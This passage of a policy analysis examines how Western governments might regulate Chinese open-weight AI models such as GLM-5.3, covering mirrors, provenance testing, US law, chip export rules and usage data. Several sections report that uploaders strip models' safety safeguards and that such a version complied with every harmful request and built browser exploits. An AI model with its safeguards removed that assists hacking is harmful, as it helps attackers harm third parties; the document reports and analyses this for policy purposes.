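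Western officials have less power over ModelScope, a similar repository run by Alibaba. Zhipu publishes models there too, although noze found GLM-5.3 on neither site on 18 August, a week before the release. The Digital Services Act covers foreign hosts that serve Europeans, and Alibaba has European assets, but Chinese regulators could order the site to delete a model much more easily. If Hugging Face alone complied with a removal order, a German engineer could still download any copy on ModelScope.

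### Mirrors and private copies

Announcing that a model will be withdrawn may prompt people to make more copies. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, said it would ban models of real people after pressure from payment companies, and gave uploaders a short time before it removed the models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how Civitai users organised an archive on the chat service Discord, downloaded the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face.

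GLM-5.3 is far larger than those image models, but its size would not prevent the same response. At one byte per parameter, the main model takes up about 753 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can download in about 100 minutes.

Every mirror has its own operator, so a regulator would have to send a new notice to each, and file-sharing networks have no central operator. The AI Act also does not make someone a provider just for keeping weights on a disk. Even if only one in a thousand of the downloads recorded by 2 September were a complete copy on a separate machine, there would be more than 500 such copies, and the owner of any of them could start distributing the model again.

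### Modified versions under new names

Within days, other people began publishing converted versions of GLM-5.3, which store each parameter less precisely so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. By 2 September, one company's converted files had 74,544 downloads, and one programmer's conversion of Flash had 27,387. These files are in other people's accounts, so they would stay online if Zhipu deleted its own pages.

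Some uploaders also remove a model's safeguards. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having their safeguards removed. In early October it took down a version of GLM-5.3 that the uploader had advertised for offensive hacking. The uploader's other modified version of GLM-5.3 stayed up, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Hugging Face did not explain the difference.

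Its policy prohibits models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, and a model without safeguards is not necessarily designed for either purpose. But if the decision depends on how an uploader advertises a model, the uploader can keep it online by changing the description.

The AI Act rarely makes these uploaders responsible, because removing safeguards takes far less computation than the one-third test requires. Criminal law may cover some of them. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to punish anyone who distributes a program designed or adapted mainly for attacking computer systems and intends others to use it that way. A prosecutor would first have to identify the person behind the account and then prove that intent.

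### Identifying a renamed model

An official who suspects that a model is GLM-5.3 under another name can start by comparing file hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it identifies exact copies with practically no errors. Changing a single parameter changes the hash, so it cannot identify a converted or modified version. Those versions usually keep most parameters close to their original values, so an investigator with both sets of weights can compare them directly.

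Similarity between two models' weights is weak evidence that one was derived from the other until someone has measured how often unrelated models are as similar. In July 2025 an anonymous group claimed that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen, because a statistical comparison of the two gave a correlation of 0.927. Huawei denied it.

If a company only sells access to the suspect model, the investigator may not have its files. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for this situation. The test gives two models the same prompts, measures how similar their answers are, and compares the result with the similarity between models known to be unrelated. On two collections with more than 600 models in total, 90% to 95% of the models it flagged were derived from the suspected original, and it found 80% to 90%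 of all the derived models.

The largest model in those collections had 4 billion parameters, and GLM-5.3 has nearly 190 times as many, so the error rates may not apply to it. Even if they do, a search of a whole repository could flag more unrelated models than real derivatives. Suppose officials test 100,000 models, of which 500 come from GLM-5.3, and the test finds 85% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would find 425 derivatives and wrongly flag 995 other models, so about 70% of the flagged models would be false positives. The test is better suited to checking a model that officials already suspect. It cannot find a model that nobody offers to the public.

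### Duties before and after release

Many of the duties in frontier laws assume that the developer still controls the model.

| Duty | Closed model | Once the weights are public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor use | Developer can check requests on its servers | Developer sees its own service and depends on reports about the rest |
| Correct a fault | Developer updates the model for everyone | Developer publishes a new version, which nobody has to install |
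| Withdraw the model | Developer switches it off | Developer deletes its own page |
| Test for dangerous abilities | Useful before and after release | Needed before release, when the result can still change the decision |
| Release in stages | Developer can widen access and reverse it | Possible until the developer publishes the weights |
| Document the model | Useful | More useful, because strangers run the model |

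Faults in open-weight models are harder to correct than faults in ordinary open-source software. The owner of a web server wants a security flaw fixed because it puts them at risk. A new version of GLM-5.3 that refuses more hacking requests protects other people, so a user who wants help with hacking has good reason to keep the old version.

According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's code of practice encourages open-weight developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warnings to the companies that build on their models.

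A test before publication should measure what the model can do after someone has tried to make it more dangerous. OpenAI did this before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its "High" danger level. In biology it was slightly better than existing open models. OpenAI was judging its own product, though outside experts reviewed the method.

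Governments often test open models too late for the results to affect the decision to release them. CAISI published its assessment of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 model 22 days after the company released it.

Before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, Zhipu gave selected security partners access in a controlled environment and invited maintainers of open-source software to have their code scanned for flaws. It had planned to wait two weeks but published the weights after 11 days. Zhipu says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, Axios reported. Eleven days is little time to repair so many flaws. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives developers 90 days to fix one.

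### Safeguards that last longer

People can remove the safeguards that a developer adds to a finished model, usually at little cost. Stokel-Walker reports that in September Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 with its safety restrictions removed, and the model complied with every harmful request in one set of tests. In separate tests it built working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, the model's developer, but the first result roughly agrees with a claim by the uploader whose model Hugging Face removed. The uploader says that another modified version refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests.

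Gomes (2026) points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that some closed models have a similar weakness, because their developers let customers adapt them. Unlike the publisher of open weights, the developer of a closed model can still refuse a customer or inspect the adapted model.

Researchers have tried to make added safeguards harder to remove. Qi, Wei and colleagues retested two published methods in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) and found that small changes to the test could make the protection fail. A safeguard that withstands its developers' own attacks may therefore offer little protection against attacks by others.

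Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has worked better than adding safeguards later. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out text that could help someone make biological weapons, then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge, using up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of relevant text. These models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added later, and were no worse at unrelated tasks.

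O'Brien and colleagues also showed that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user gives it or that it finds with a search tool. GLM-5.3 has more than 100 times as many parameters as their models, and larger models can often learn more from the same text. Biology is easier to filter than hacking. A developer can remove specialised papers on dangerous viruses without making the model worse at most things, but knowing how to exploit a program overlaps heavily with knowing how to write one. If GLM-5.3's hacking skills came from later training, as Zhipu says, filtering the original data would not have been enough.

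A mandate could reasonably require developers to filter biological weapons material out of training data, at least for models whose weights they plan to publish. Developers of models that are capable of hacking face a harder choice between delaying publication and not publishing at all.

### What American law protects

The US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict publication. In the 1990s the government required Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, to get an export licence before publishing an encryption program. He sued, and a federal judge held that source code is speech. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco agreed that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a government control on speech before publication. The court then withdrew the panel's decision so that more judges could hear the case, but the government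 relaxed its export rules before they decided it. The panel's decision in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* is therefore influential but not binding.

Other appeals courts have since treated code as speech. *Junger v. Daley* (2000) held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) nevertheless upheld an order that barred a website from posting a program for copying DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

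A lawyer defending the publication of weights would rely on *Junger*, and the government would rely on *Corley*. The government could add that hardly anyone reads 753 billion numbers to learn an idea, although researchers do study weights to understand how models work. A law requiring official permission before publication would be the hardest to defend, because it would resemble the scheme in Bernstein's case. A duty to test a model and publish the results would be easier.

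The problem remains even when a model is Chinese. Zhipu probably has no First Amendment rights in China, but Americans have a right to receive foreign material. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office delivered communist mail from abroad only to people who asked for it. In 2020 a federal judge also blocked a ban on TikTok downloads, partly because the president's emergency powers over foreign trade do not extend to "informational materials". Congress can go further than the president, and the Supreme Court upheld its 2024 law against TikTok's Chinese ownership. But that law concerned a company that could keep collecting Americans' data, and Zhipu does not collect data from a model running on someone's own computer.

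Export rules do not control published weights either, because they generally exclude software and technology that anyone can obtain freely. In its last days, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of some closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The rule left out published weights and closed models weaker than the best open one. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to comply. The Commerce Department could try to narrow the exclusion for freely available software and technology, as it did in 2020 for files used to print guns, but lawyers would challenge that with the arguments from Bernstein's case.

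### Whether restricting open weights makes people safer

Washington was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models in the summer of 2026. Nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies objected that a ban on downloads would weaken start-ups without stopping the models from spreading, according to TechRadar's *In a twist of irony*. On the other side, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the announcement of GLM-5.3 by warning about open models with near-state-of-the-art hacking skills. Both sides have a stake in the outcome, since the start-ups depend on free weights and OpenAI competes with open models.

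The July attack on Hugging Face gives supporters of open weights a good example. According to Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026), the company's security team turned to GLM-5.2 only after a leading American model could not help. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, an opinion piece published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that openness makes the technology safer by exposing it to scrutiny, and accuses the closed developers of lobbying against competitors that have almost caught up. Since the attack, OpenAI has admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders fuller access to its models. Such a programme solves part of the problem without publishing any weights, but it helps only defenders who join before an attack.

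Gomes argues more broadly that restricting access moves risk somewhere less visible. People who cannot get open models legally may turn to unofficial copies or to providers outside Western rules. Countries without powerful computers of their own would also lose their most practical way to adapt advanced AI. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips that AI needs.

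The evidence for this displacement is mostly indirect. For example, one network smuggled at least $160 million of restricted chips, and 69% of 302 security managers surveyed suspected or knew that staff were using forbidden AI tools. Both findings suggest that people get around restrictions, but neither shows whether the use that continues despite them does more harm than open access would. Gomes also accepts that more people would stay within supervised channels if governments offered them a good alternative.

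Özcan and colleagues argue that, because publishing a model's weights is irreversible, developers should do so only when there is credible evidence that they can manage its risks. They recommend partial access for models that fall short. They acknowledge that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open weights, but think that waiting to learn from such misuse would risk serious harm.

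A rough calculation shows how much depends on irreversibility. Let H be the harm a dangerous model would do, and p the chance that a check finds the danger and stops the release. Let s be the share of the harm that the developer could still prevent after release, and a the share that would happen anyway because people can already get a similar model. B is the benefit that users lose each month while they wait. A check that lasts t months is worthwhile when:

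p(1 − s)(1 − a)H > Bt

As an invented example, suppose H is $10 billion, p is 2%, B is $50 million a month, and no similar model is available. If the weights are open, s is close to zero, and a check of up to four months is worthwhile. If the developer of a closed model could prevent 90% of the harm by switching it off, the limit falls to 12 days. The formula leaves out the attacks that defenders would have stopped by using the model sooner.

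The argument against a check is much stronger when a, the share of the harm that would happen anyway, is high. At 90%, the limit for the open model also falls to 12 days. This favours checking the first open model to reach a dangerous ability over checking later ones. GLM-5.3 may have been such a model in August. Zhipu reported that the model solved 105 tasks in ExploitGym, a test of building exploits, while Kimi K3 solved 36 with the same token budget.

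The case for banning downloads of a model that is already public is weaker. Criminals could still get GLM-5.3 from a mirror site, so a ban would mainly take it away from law-abiding defenders and start-ups in the country that imposed it.

Outsiders can check a model before its weights are published only if the developer cooperates or a government with authority over the developer orders it. For a Chinese laboratory that government is Beijing, which may soon require export licences for some weights. The Commission can demand a risk assessment from the provider of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, but if it has no contact at the company, it may not learn of the model until the weights are published. Zhipu already gives outside security partners early access, so AISI or the AI Office could ask for the same access before Zhipu's next release.

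## Placing duties on business users, cloud providers and chip suppliers

If Zhipu refuses to let outsiders test its next model before release, Western governments can still regulate other companies involved in its use or development. American and German businesses use Chinese models, American cloud companies run them for customers, and Chinese laboratories often train them on chips that American law controls. But none of these companies built the model, so duties on them mostly affect who uses it and how much its developer earns, and do little to make the developer more careful.

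### Bans on government and contractor use

The narrowest of these measures is already in force. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from the IT systems of federal civilian agencies, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The order covers only DeepSeek, but Reuters found in September that a federal website for searching proposed regulations ran on a model from Alibaba, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

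The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party want much wider restrictions. Their joint report of 20 November makes 12 recommendations, which Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* describes. None had become law by the end of the month. These five would affect users most directly:

| Recommendation | Who would have to act | What it would miss |
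| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibit Chinese models in government systems | Federal agencies | All private use |
| Prohibit them in federal contract work | Companies that sell to the government | Those companies' other work |
| Remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure | Operators of power grids, water systems and similar services | Functions that nobody has classed as sensitive |
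| Stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them | Recipients of the grants | Free weights, which nobody has to buy |
| Create an AI bill of materials, a list of the models and components in a product | Software suppliers | Models that a company uses internally and never sells |

A law Congress passed in 2018 bars federal agencies from contracting with any company that uses equipment from the Chinese telecoms manufacturers Huawei or ZTE as an essential part of its systems. The ban applies even if the company doesn't use the equipment for government work. A similar rule for AI could make a bank with one federal contract remove Alibaba's Qwen from its customer chatbot. According to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, the committees propose to ban Chinese models in the performance of federal contracts, which suggests a narrower rule that covers only the government's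 work.

Either version works only if companies know which models they use. Composer 2, a model offered in the programming tool Cursor, is based on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so a contractor whose engineers use Cursor may be relying on a model built on Chinese weights and sold under an American brand. A bill of materials would show this if every supplier in the chain filled it in honestly.

Companies that gave up Chinese models would probably pay more. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token through an API. At that ratio, a company that spends $100,000 a year on a Chinese model would pay $3 million for the same number of tokens, though many would choose a cheaper American model or use AI less. Replacing a model built into a company's products can also take months. The committees argue that waiting makes these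 problems worse. After a congressional warning in 2012, small and rural carriers kept buying Huawei and ZTE equipment because it was affordable and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

The evidence that business use is dangerous is weaker. The committees did not establish that Chinese models had led to a cyberattack or a leak at the companies they examined (Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's maker, Anysphere). DoorDash told them it treats the models' outputs as untrusted and checks model files against cryptographic hashes. Uren finds the committees' account of the risks vague, since any AI system may have weaknesses that are hard to detect.

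The committees' foreword gives a more concrete example of harm. In September and October 2026 someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A ban on Chinese models in banks would not have stopped the attacker, who had no reason to obey it.

The proposed bans also depend on which country a model comes from. A Chinese laboratory that published a safety framework and admitted auditors would lose its federal customers just as one that did neither would, so the bans give Chinese developers no reason to become more careful. A procurement rule could give them one by excluding any model, Chinese or American, whose developer had not met a set of safety duties.

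### Making companies say what they use

Trump administration officials at the Treasury and the White House science office have discussed a milder measure, three people told Reuters. Companies would have to post their use of Chinese models on their websites. This would apply to Airbnb, whose customer-service agent uses Qwen. Officials hoped to discourage the use of Chinese AI without restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. Reuters could not establish whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule.

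Posting a sentence on a website is almost no burden to a company unless customers or politicians object to it. The plan would therefore work best on famous consumer brands and hardly at all on little-known parts suppliers. Regulators would also struggle to catch a company that did not disclose a model it ran on its own machines.

Companies could challenge a disclosure rule under the First Amendment. The Supreme Court has let governments require factual and uncontroversial statements from advertisers since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). But in *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), a federal appeals court struck down a requirement that companies describe some products as not found to be free of minerals that financed war in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A plain statement that a chatbot uses Qwen would be easier to defend than a warning that the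 chatbot endangers national security.

Attention from Congress may have some effect even without a rule. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, Mint reports. It also had a commercial reason, because SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, bought Cursor in August. But Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, expects companies and utilities to go on ignoring security in pursuit of lower costs (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

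### Companies that host the weights

Cloud companies that run Chinese open-weight models for customers have few duties specific to AI, because neither New York's law nor the AI Act normally holds them responsible for the model. They must still follow general laws on privacy, cybersecurity and exports.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report when one of them trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not completed the rule when the Biden administration ended. The rule would not have applied to hosting Kimi K3 for an American business, because the business is not training a model.

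Hosts could do much more, because they control a model on their servers much as a developer controls a closed model. They can filter requests and cut off all their users at once. A law could require any company that hosts a frontier model to verify customers who want help with hacking, report serious incidents, and switch the model off when a regulator finds an urgent danger. Requiring a summary of the training data would make less sense, since a host knows only what the developer has published. A stricter law could forbid cloud companies to host a frontier model until its developer had published a safety framework and test results, which would put some pressure on developers that want to reach Amazon's customers.

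Safeguards raise the price of a cheap model by a larger percentage than that of an expensive one. Suppose filtering costs 2 cents for every dollar that customers spend on a closed model, and an open model does the same work for a thirtieth of the price, about 3.3 cents. If the filter costs the same per request, it raises the open model's price by 60%, to 5.3 cents. The open model would still be about 95% cheaper, so few customers would return to the closed one. But a large customer might rent bare servers, load the weights itself and skip the filter.

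A hosting duty would also miss companies that run the model on their own machines, and customers who send their requests to a host abroad or to Moonshot. American cloud companies would bear the cost, and Moonshot would lose money only if fewer hosts wanted its models. The duty would still cover many ordinary users, who would rather use a ready-made service than maintain a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

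### The remote-access rule

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could apparently still rent the same chips in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as data centres there sold computing to Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations.

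BIS reversed that position in an interim final rule released on 16 November 2026. The rule took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies based in China or certain other countries more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip power. Companies whose ultimate parent is based there count too, and the limit applies across data centres that are linked to work as one.

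The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the limit as about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. If each chip sustains 10^15 operations a second, 750 chips could do the estimated 5.8 × 10^24 operations used to train Kimi K2.5 in about three months. They would need about ten months for 2 × 10^25 operations, roughly the size of the largest Chinese training runs, and more than four years for 10^26. A laboratory could therefore still rent, without a licence, enough chips to train a model the size of Kimi K2.5, but not a much larger one.

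This is far stricter than a limit Nvidia set for its own customers. Earlier in November, Nvidia told data centres that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. If a data centre's business is proportional to the chips it rents out, one with 10,000 chips could have rented 4,900 of them to Chinese customers.

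The rule puts much of the work on suppliers and data centres:

- Exporters must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers' ownership. If the data centre cannot or will not say, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).
- Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.
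- Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is based in the United States or has an American parent. In that case they must report every month.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that American data-centre companies get no exemption from the limit on Chinese customers. The limit is less than half of what a Biden-era rule would have let companies export without a licence as a small order. The only notable exception is for computing used solely for a commercial recommender system, such as one that suggests products in an online shop.

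The rule may not last in its present form. The law firm WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority for every part of it, because BIS had earlier supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, the Remote Access Security Act, which Congress has not passed. BIS (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement within the government. Data-centre companies are likely to contest BIS's claim that existing rules have banned supplying chips for some of this remote use since 2023. BIS will accept comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

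The rule does not cover computing inside China, whether on domestic chips or on American chips already there. It also seems not to cover an American cloud company that runs Kimi K3 for American customers, because the company is not providing the computing to Moonshot. The rule could therefore make publishing weights more attractive to a Chinese laboratory. A laboratory that cannot rent enough chips outside China will find it harder to sell its own service abroad, while published weights run on the customer's hardware.

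A licence for computing could also impose safety duties. BIS could approve a Chinese laboratory's request to rent 5,000 chips on condition that it let outsiders test the finished model before release. The rule contains no such condition, and BIS reviews applications case by case. China would probably object that the United States was using chips to regulate Chinese companies. But a laboratory that needs the computing would gain something by agreeing, whereas one that only receives a letter from EU regulators would not.

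### Chip sales and the defence bill

While BIS was limiting rentals, the Commerce Department had been approving sales. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe. Alibaba's 75,000 chips are a hundred times the number it could rent abroad without a licence. On the same assumption about chip speed, they could perform 10^26 operations in about 15 days. None had shipped as of May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

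In late 2026, members of Congress from both parties were trying to attach stricter chip limits to the annual defence bill, with support from both parties' leaders in the House. The revised AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require exporters to be able to verify where their chips are. Neither had become law as of 1 December 2026.

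A sales ban would cost Nvidia and AMD revenue, and location checks would also burden data centres that have no Chinese customers. Smugglers could still move chips through third countries. On 23 November the Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, which means American suppliers need a licence to export controlled technology to them. One of them is Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

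### Whether chip limits slow Chinese developers

Uren concludes that trying to hamper Chinese laboratories has not worked as hoped. The lag measurements partly support this, since the best Chinese models are only about four to eight months behind after four years of restrictions. The shortage of computing power may also have encouraged Chinese laboratories to train models more efficiently.

Other evidence suggests that the limits do matter. The largest Chinese training runs used about a third of the computation that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Chinese laboratories could also rent foreign chips through most of those years, so their record reflects limits with a large gap. Nobody knows how close to the frontier they would be without any limits.

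Tighter chip limits could offset part of the lead that an American developer loses to a mandate. If they lengthened a four-month lead to six months, a three-month delay before release would leave the developer three months ahead instead of one. But scarce computing power also helps keep Chinese models below 10^26 operations, and no American frontier law applies to them below that level.

### Sanctions over distillation

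American officials have threatened to punish Chinese companies for distilling American models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused China in April 2026 of stealing American laboratories' intellectual property on an "industrial scale". In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration could sanction companies found guilty of it. The National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint warning in September. By November, however, officials had not punished any Chinese AI companies, The Straits Times reported.

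The Commerce Department had already put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, on the ground that it supported China's military modernisation. The listing controls what Americans may send to Zhipu but does not stop them from downloading its models, so GLM-5.3 spread through the United States.

Treasury sanctions could go further by freezing a company's American assets and forbidding Americans to do business with it. They would end American subscriptions to the company's service and its paid agreements with large users. Free downloads of its models are harder to ban, because the exception that protected TikTok downloads in 2020 might cover them too. American businesses would have to replace the services they lost, and if the company were Chinese, China could retaliate against other American companies.

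A 2023 law directs the president to sanction foreigners responsible for significant theft of American trade secrets. To apply it to distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, the government would have to argue that answers a company sells to its customers are trade secrets. Even successful sanctions would punish only copying, so a laboratory could stop distilling and still publish an untested model.

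The House committees want closer scrutiny of American companies that sell training data to Chinese laboratories. A ban on those sales would be easier to enforce than a ban on distillation, because the sellers are in the United States. But the sellers would lose that business, and the laboratories might find suppliers elsewhere.

### Building an American alternative

The committees also want the government to support American open-weight models. Their proposed initiative would offer developers public computing power, shared test facilities and lawful access to American frontier models for training. Federal purchases would provide a market. Uren considers this their best idea. Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection AI's Beam are already available, but he thinks American open-weight models are not as good as Chinese ones.

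A good American alternative would make every restriction on Chinese models less burdensome, because businesses would have another model to switch to. But it would impose no duty on foreign developers. Customers in other countries could keep using Qwen, and anyone who wanted a model without safeguards could still download one.

The government could attach conditions to its support, such as requiring developers to test models trained on public computers for dangerous abilities before publishing the weights. Without such conditions, it might fund capable open-weight models from developers too small for the frontier laws to cover. Lawful access could also put OpenAI and Anthropic at a disadvantage, since it could mean letting subsidised competitors train on their models' answers.

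### Cutting off foreign customers

Governments can also control who receives a domestic developer's models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreign nationals in the United States. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) attributes the order to concern about the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. The department also authorised release to specific trusted partners.

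This kind of control can help foreign rivals more than a frontier mandate would. In the earlier two-firm example, the rival picks up a quarter of the sales the regulated company loses. The rival gains much more from a cut-off, which loses the company all the sales it covers, than from a small price rise, which loses it few.

It also gives customers a reason to prefer weights they can keep. A German hospital or a Japanese bank may find Claude better than Qwen, but the US government cannot switch off a copy of Qwen running on the customer's own machines. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models as one hedge for countries without a frontier developer, alongside negotiated access guarantees, nationally controlled computing and shared regional facilities.

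They consider this hedge more politically exposed than people commonly assume. Beijing's draft export rules, for example, could keep later versions from being published. The hedge is also an imperfect substitute for the strongest models. Even Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced a month after the directive, trailed the best American models at hacking. A security team that needed those American models could not have replaced them with any Chinese download.

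The November chip rule also formally removed the Biden-era export controls on model weights, which had never been applied. This gives foreign customers little assurance, because the June directive shows that the department can restrict a single company's models without a general rule.

### A border rule for models

The EU's carbon border charge makes importers of steel, cement and some other goods pay for the emissions released in making them, minus any carbon price already paid abroad. A government could similarly charge foreign AI developers the amount they save by not meeting its frontier mandate. In the earlier example, that saving was 2 cents per dollar of sales, or less than a tenth of a cent on an answer that costs 3.3 cents.

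Such a charge would hardly affect competition, and it would let a laboratory pay instead of testing its model. Money can compensate for a tonne of carbon if someone else then emits a tonne less, but it does not make an untested model safer. A better rule would admit a model only if its developer had met equivalent duties.

The AI Act is already such a rule on paper, since it applies to foreign providers before they place a model on the market, but no one in a role like an importer's has to check that they comply. A border rule could give that job to companies that host models or sell products containing them. These companies would consult a public register. A laboratory could join the register by appointing a representative, publishing a safety framework and giving a recognised tester access. Work that the laboratory already does under Chinese law would count towards these requirements. The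 register would have to list companies rather than countries. China does not require its developers to test for the most dangerous abilities, so judging by country would exclude even a careful Chinese laboratory.

How well this works depends on how the model arrives:

| | Imported steel | Foreign AI service | Weights on a local cloud | Free download |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can be made to check | The importer | Business customers and payment companies | The cloud company | Each user |
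| What officials can measure | Tonnes | Sales | Tokens | Almost nothing, since one copy can give any number of answers |
| How they can refuse entry | Customs stops the shipment | They block payments or the website | They order the host to stop | No reliable way |

Models are easier to check than steel in one respect, because AISI can download a model's weights and test its abilities directly, while an official cannot learn how much carbon a foreign furnace emitted by examining a steel beam. However, AISI cannot tell from the weights whether the developer tested those abilities before release.

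A more serious problem with the analogy is that excluding free weights achieves less than excluding dirty steel. Refusing the steel removes the sale that paid for the emissions, but a laboratory that gives its weights away loses no sale when Germany refuses them. Someone in another country can also still use them to attack a German hospital. For free downloads, a border rule would therefore have the same weaknesses as a download ban, including the constitutional problems in the United States.

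A rule limited to commercial hosts and products would avoid much of that problem. Cloud companies would have to stop offering unregistered models, and manufacturers that had built one into their machines would need time to replace it, so lawmakers might apply the rule only to models released after a certain date. China could call the rule a trade barrier, but a rule based on a developer's conduct is easier to defend than one based on its location. Under such a rule, Moonshot would have to register or lose business customers who don't want to run Kimi themselves.

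## Testing whether customers move to developers outside the rules

A developer outside the rules gains little from its cost advantage unless customers leave regulated developers for it. In 2026 many businesses started using Chinese open-weight models. To learn whether a frontier mandate caused any of them to switch, an official needs to know how many switched, what reasons they gave, and how many would have switched without the mandate.

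### What OpenRouter's figures show

The best public record comes from OpenRouter, the marketplace where DeepSeek leads, because it publishes how many tokens each model processes. A study of 100 trillion tokens by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found that the share of Chinese open models rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% at its peak in 2025, according to ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*. The 2025 average was only 11%, but The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* reported in the summer that the Chinese share had stayed above 30% every week since 8 February 2026. According to Journal du Net's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* (2026), Chinese models have led American ones almost every day since about 19 March, and by July they had nearly two-thirds of all use.

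The autumn figures below come from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, and Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

| Week in 2026 | All tokens | Chinese models | American models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7–13 September | 127 trillion | 61.2 trillion (48%) | 21.8 trillion (17%) |
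| 5–11 October | 172 trillion | 86.7 trillion (50%) | 19.0 trillion (11%) |
| 16–22 November | 210 trillion | 111.2 trillion (53%) | 19.2 trillion (9%) |

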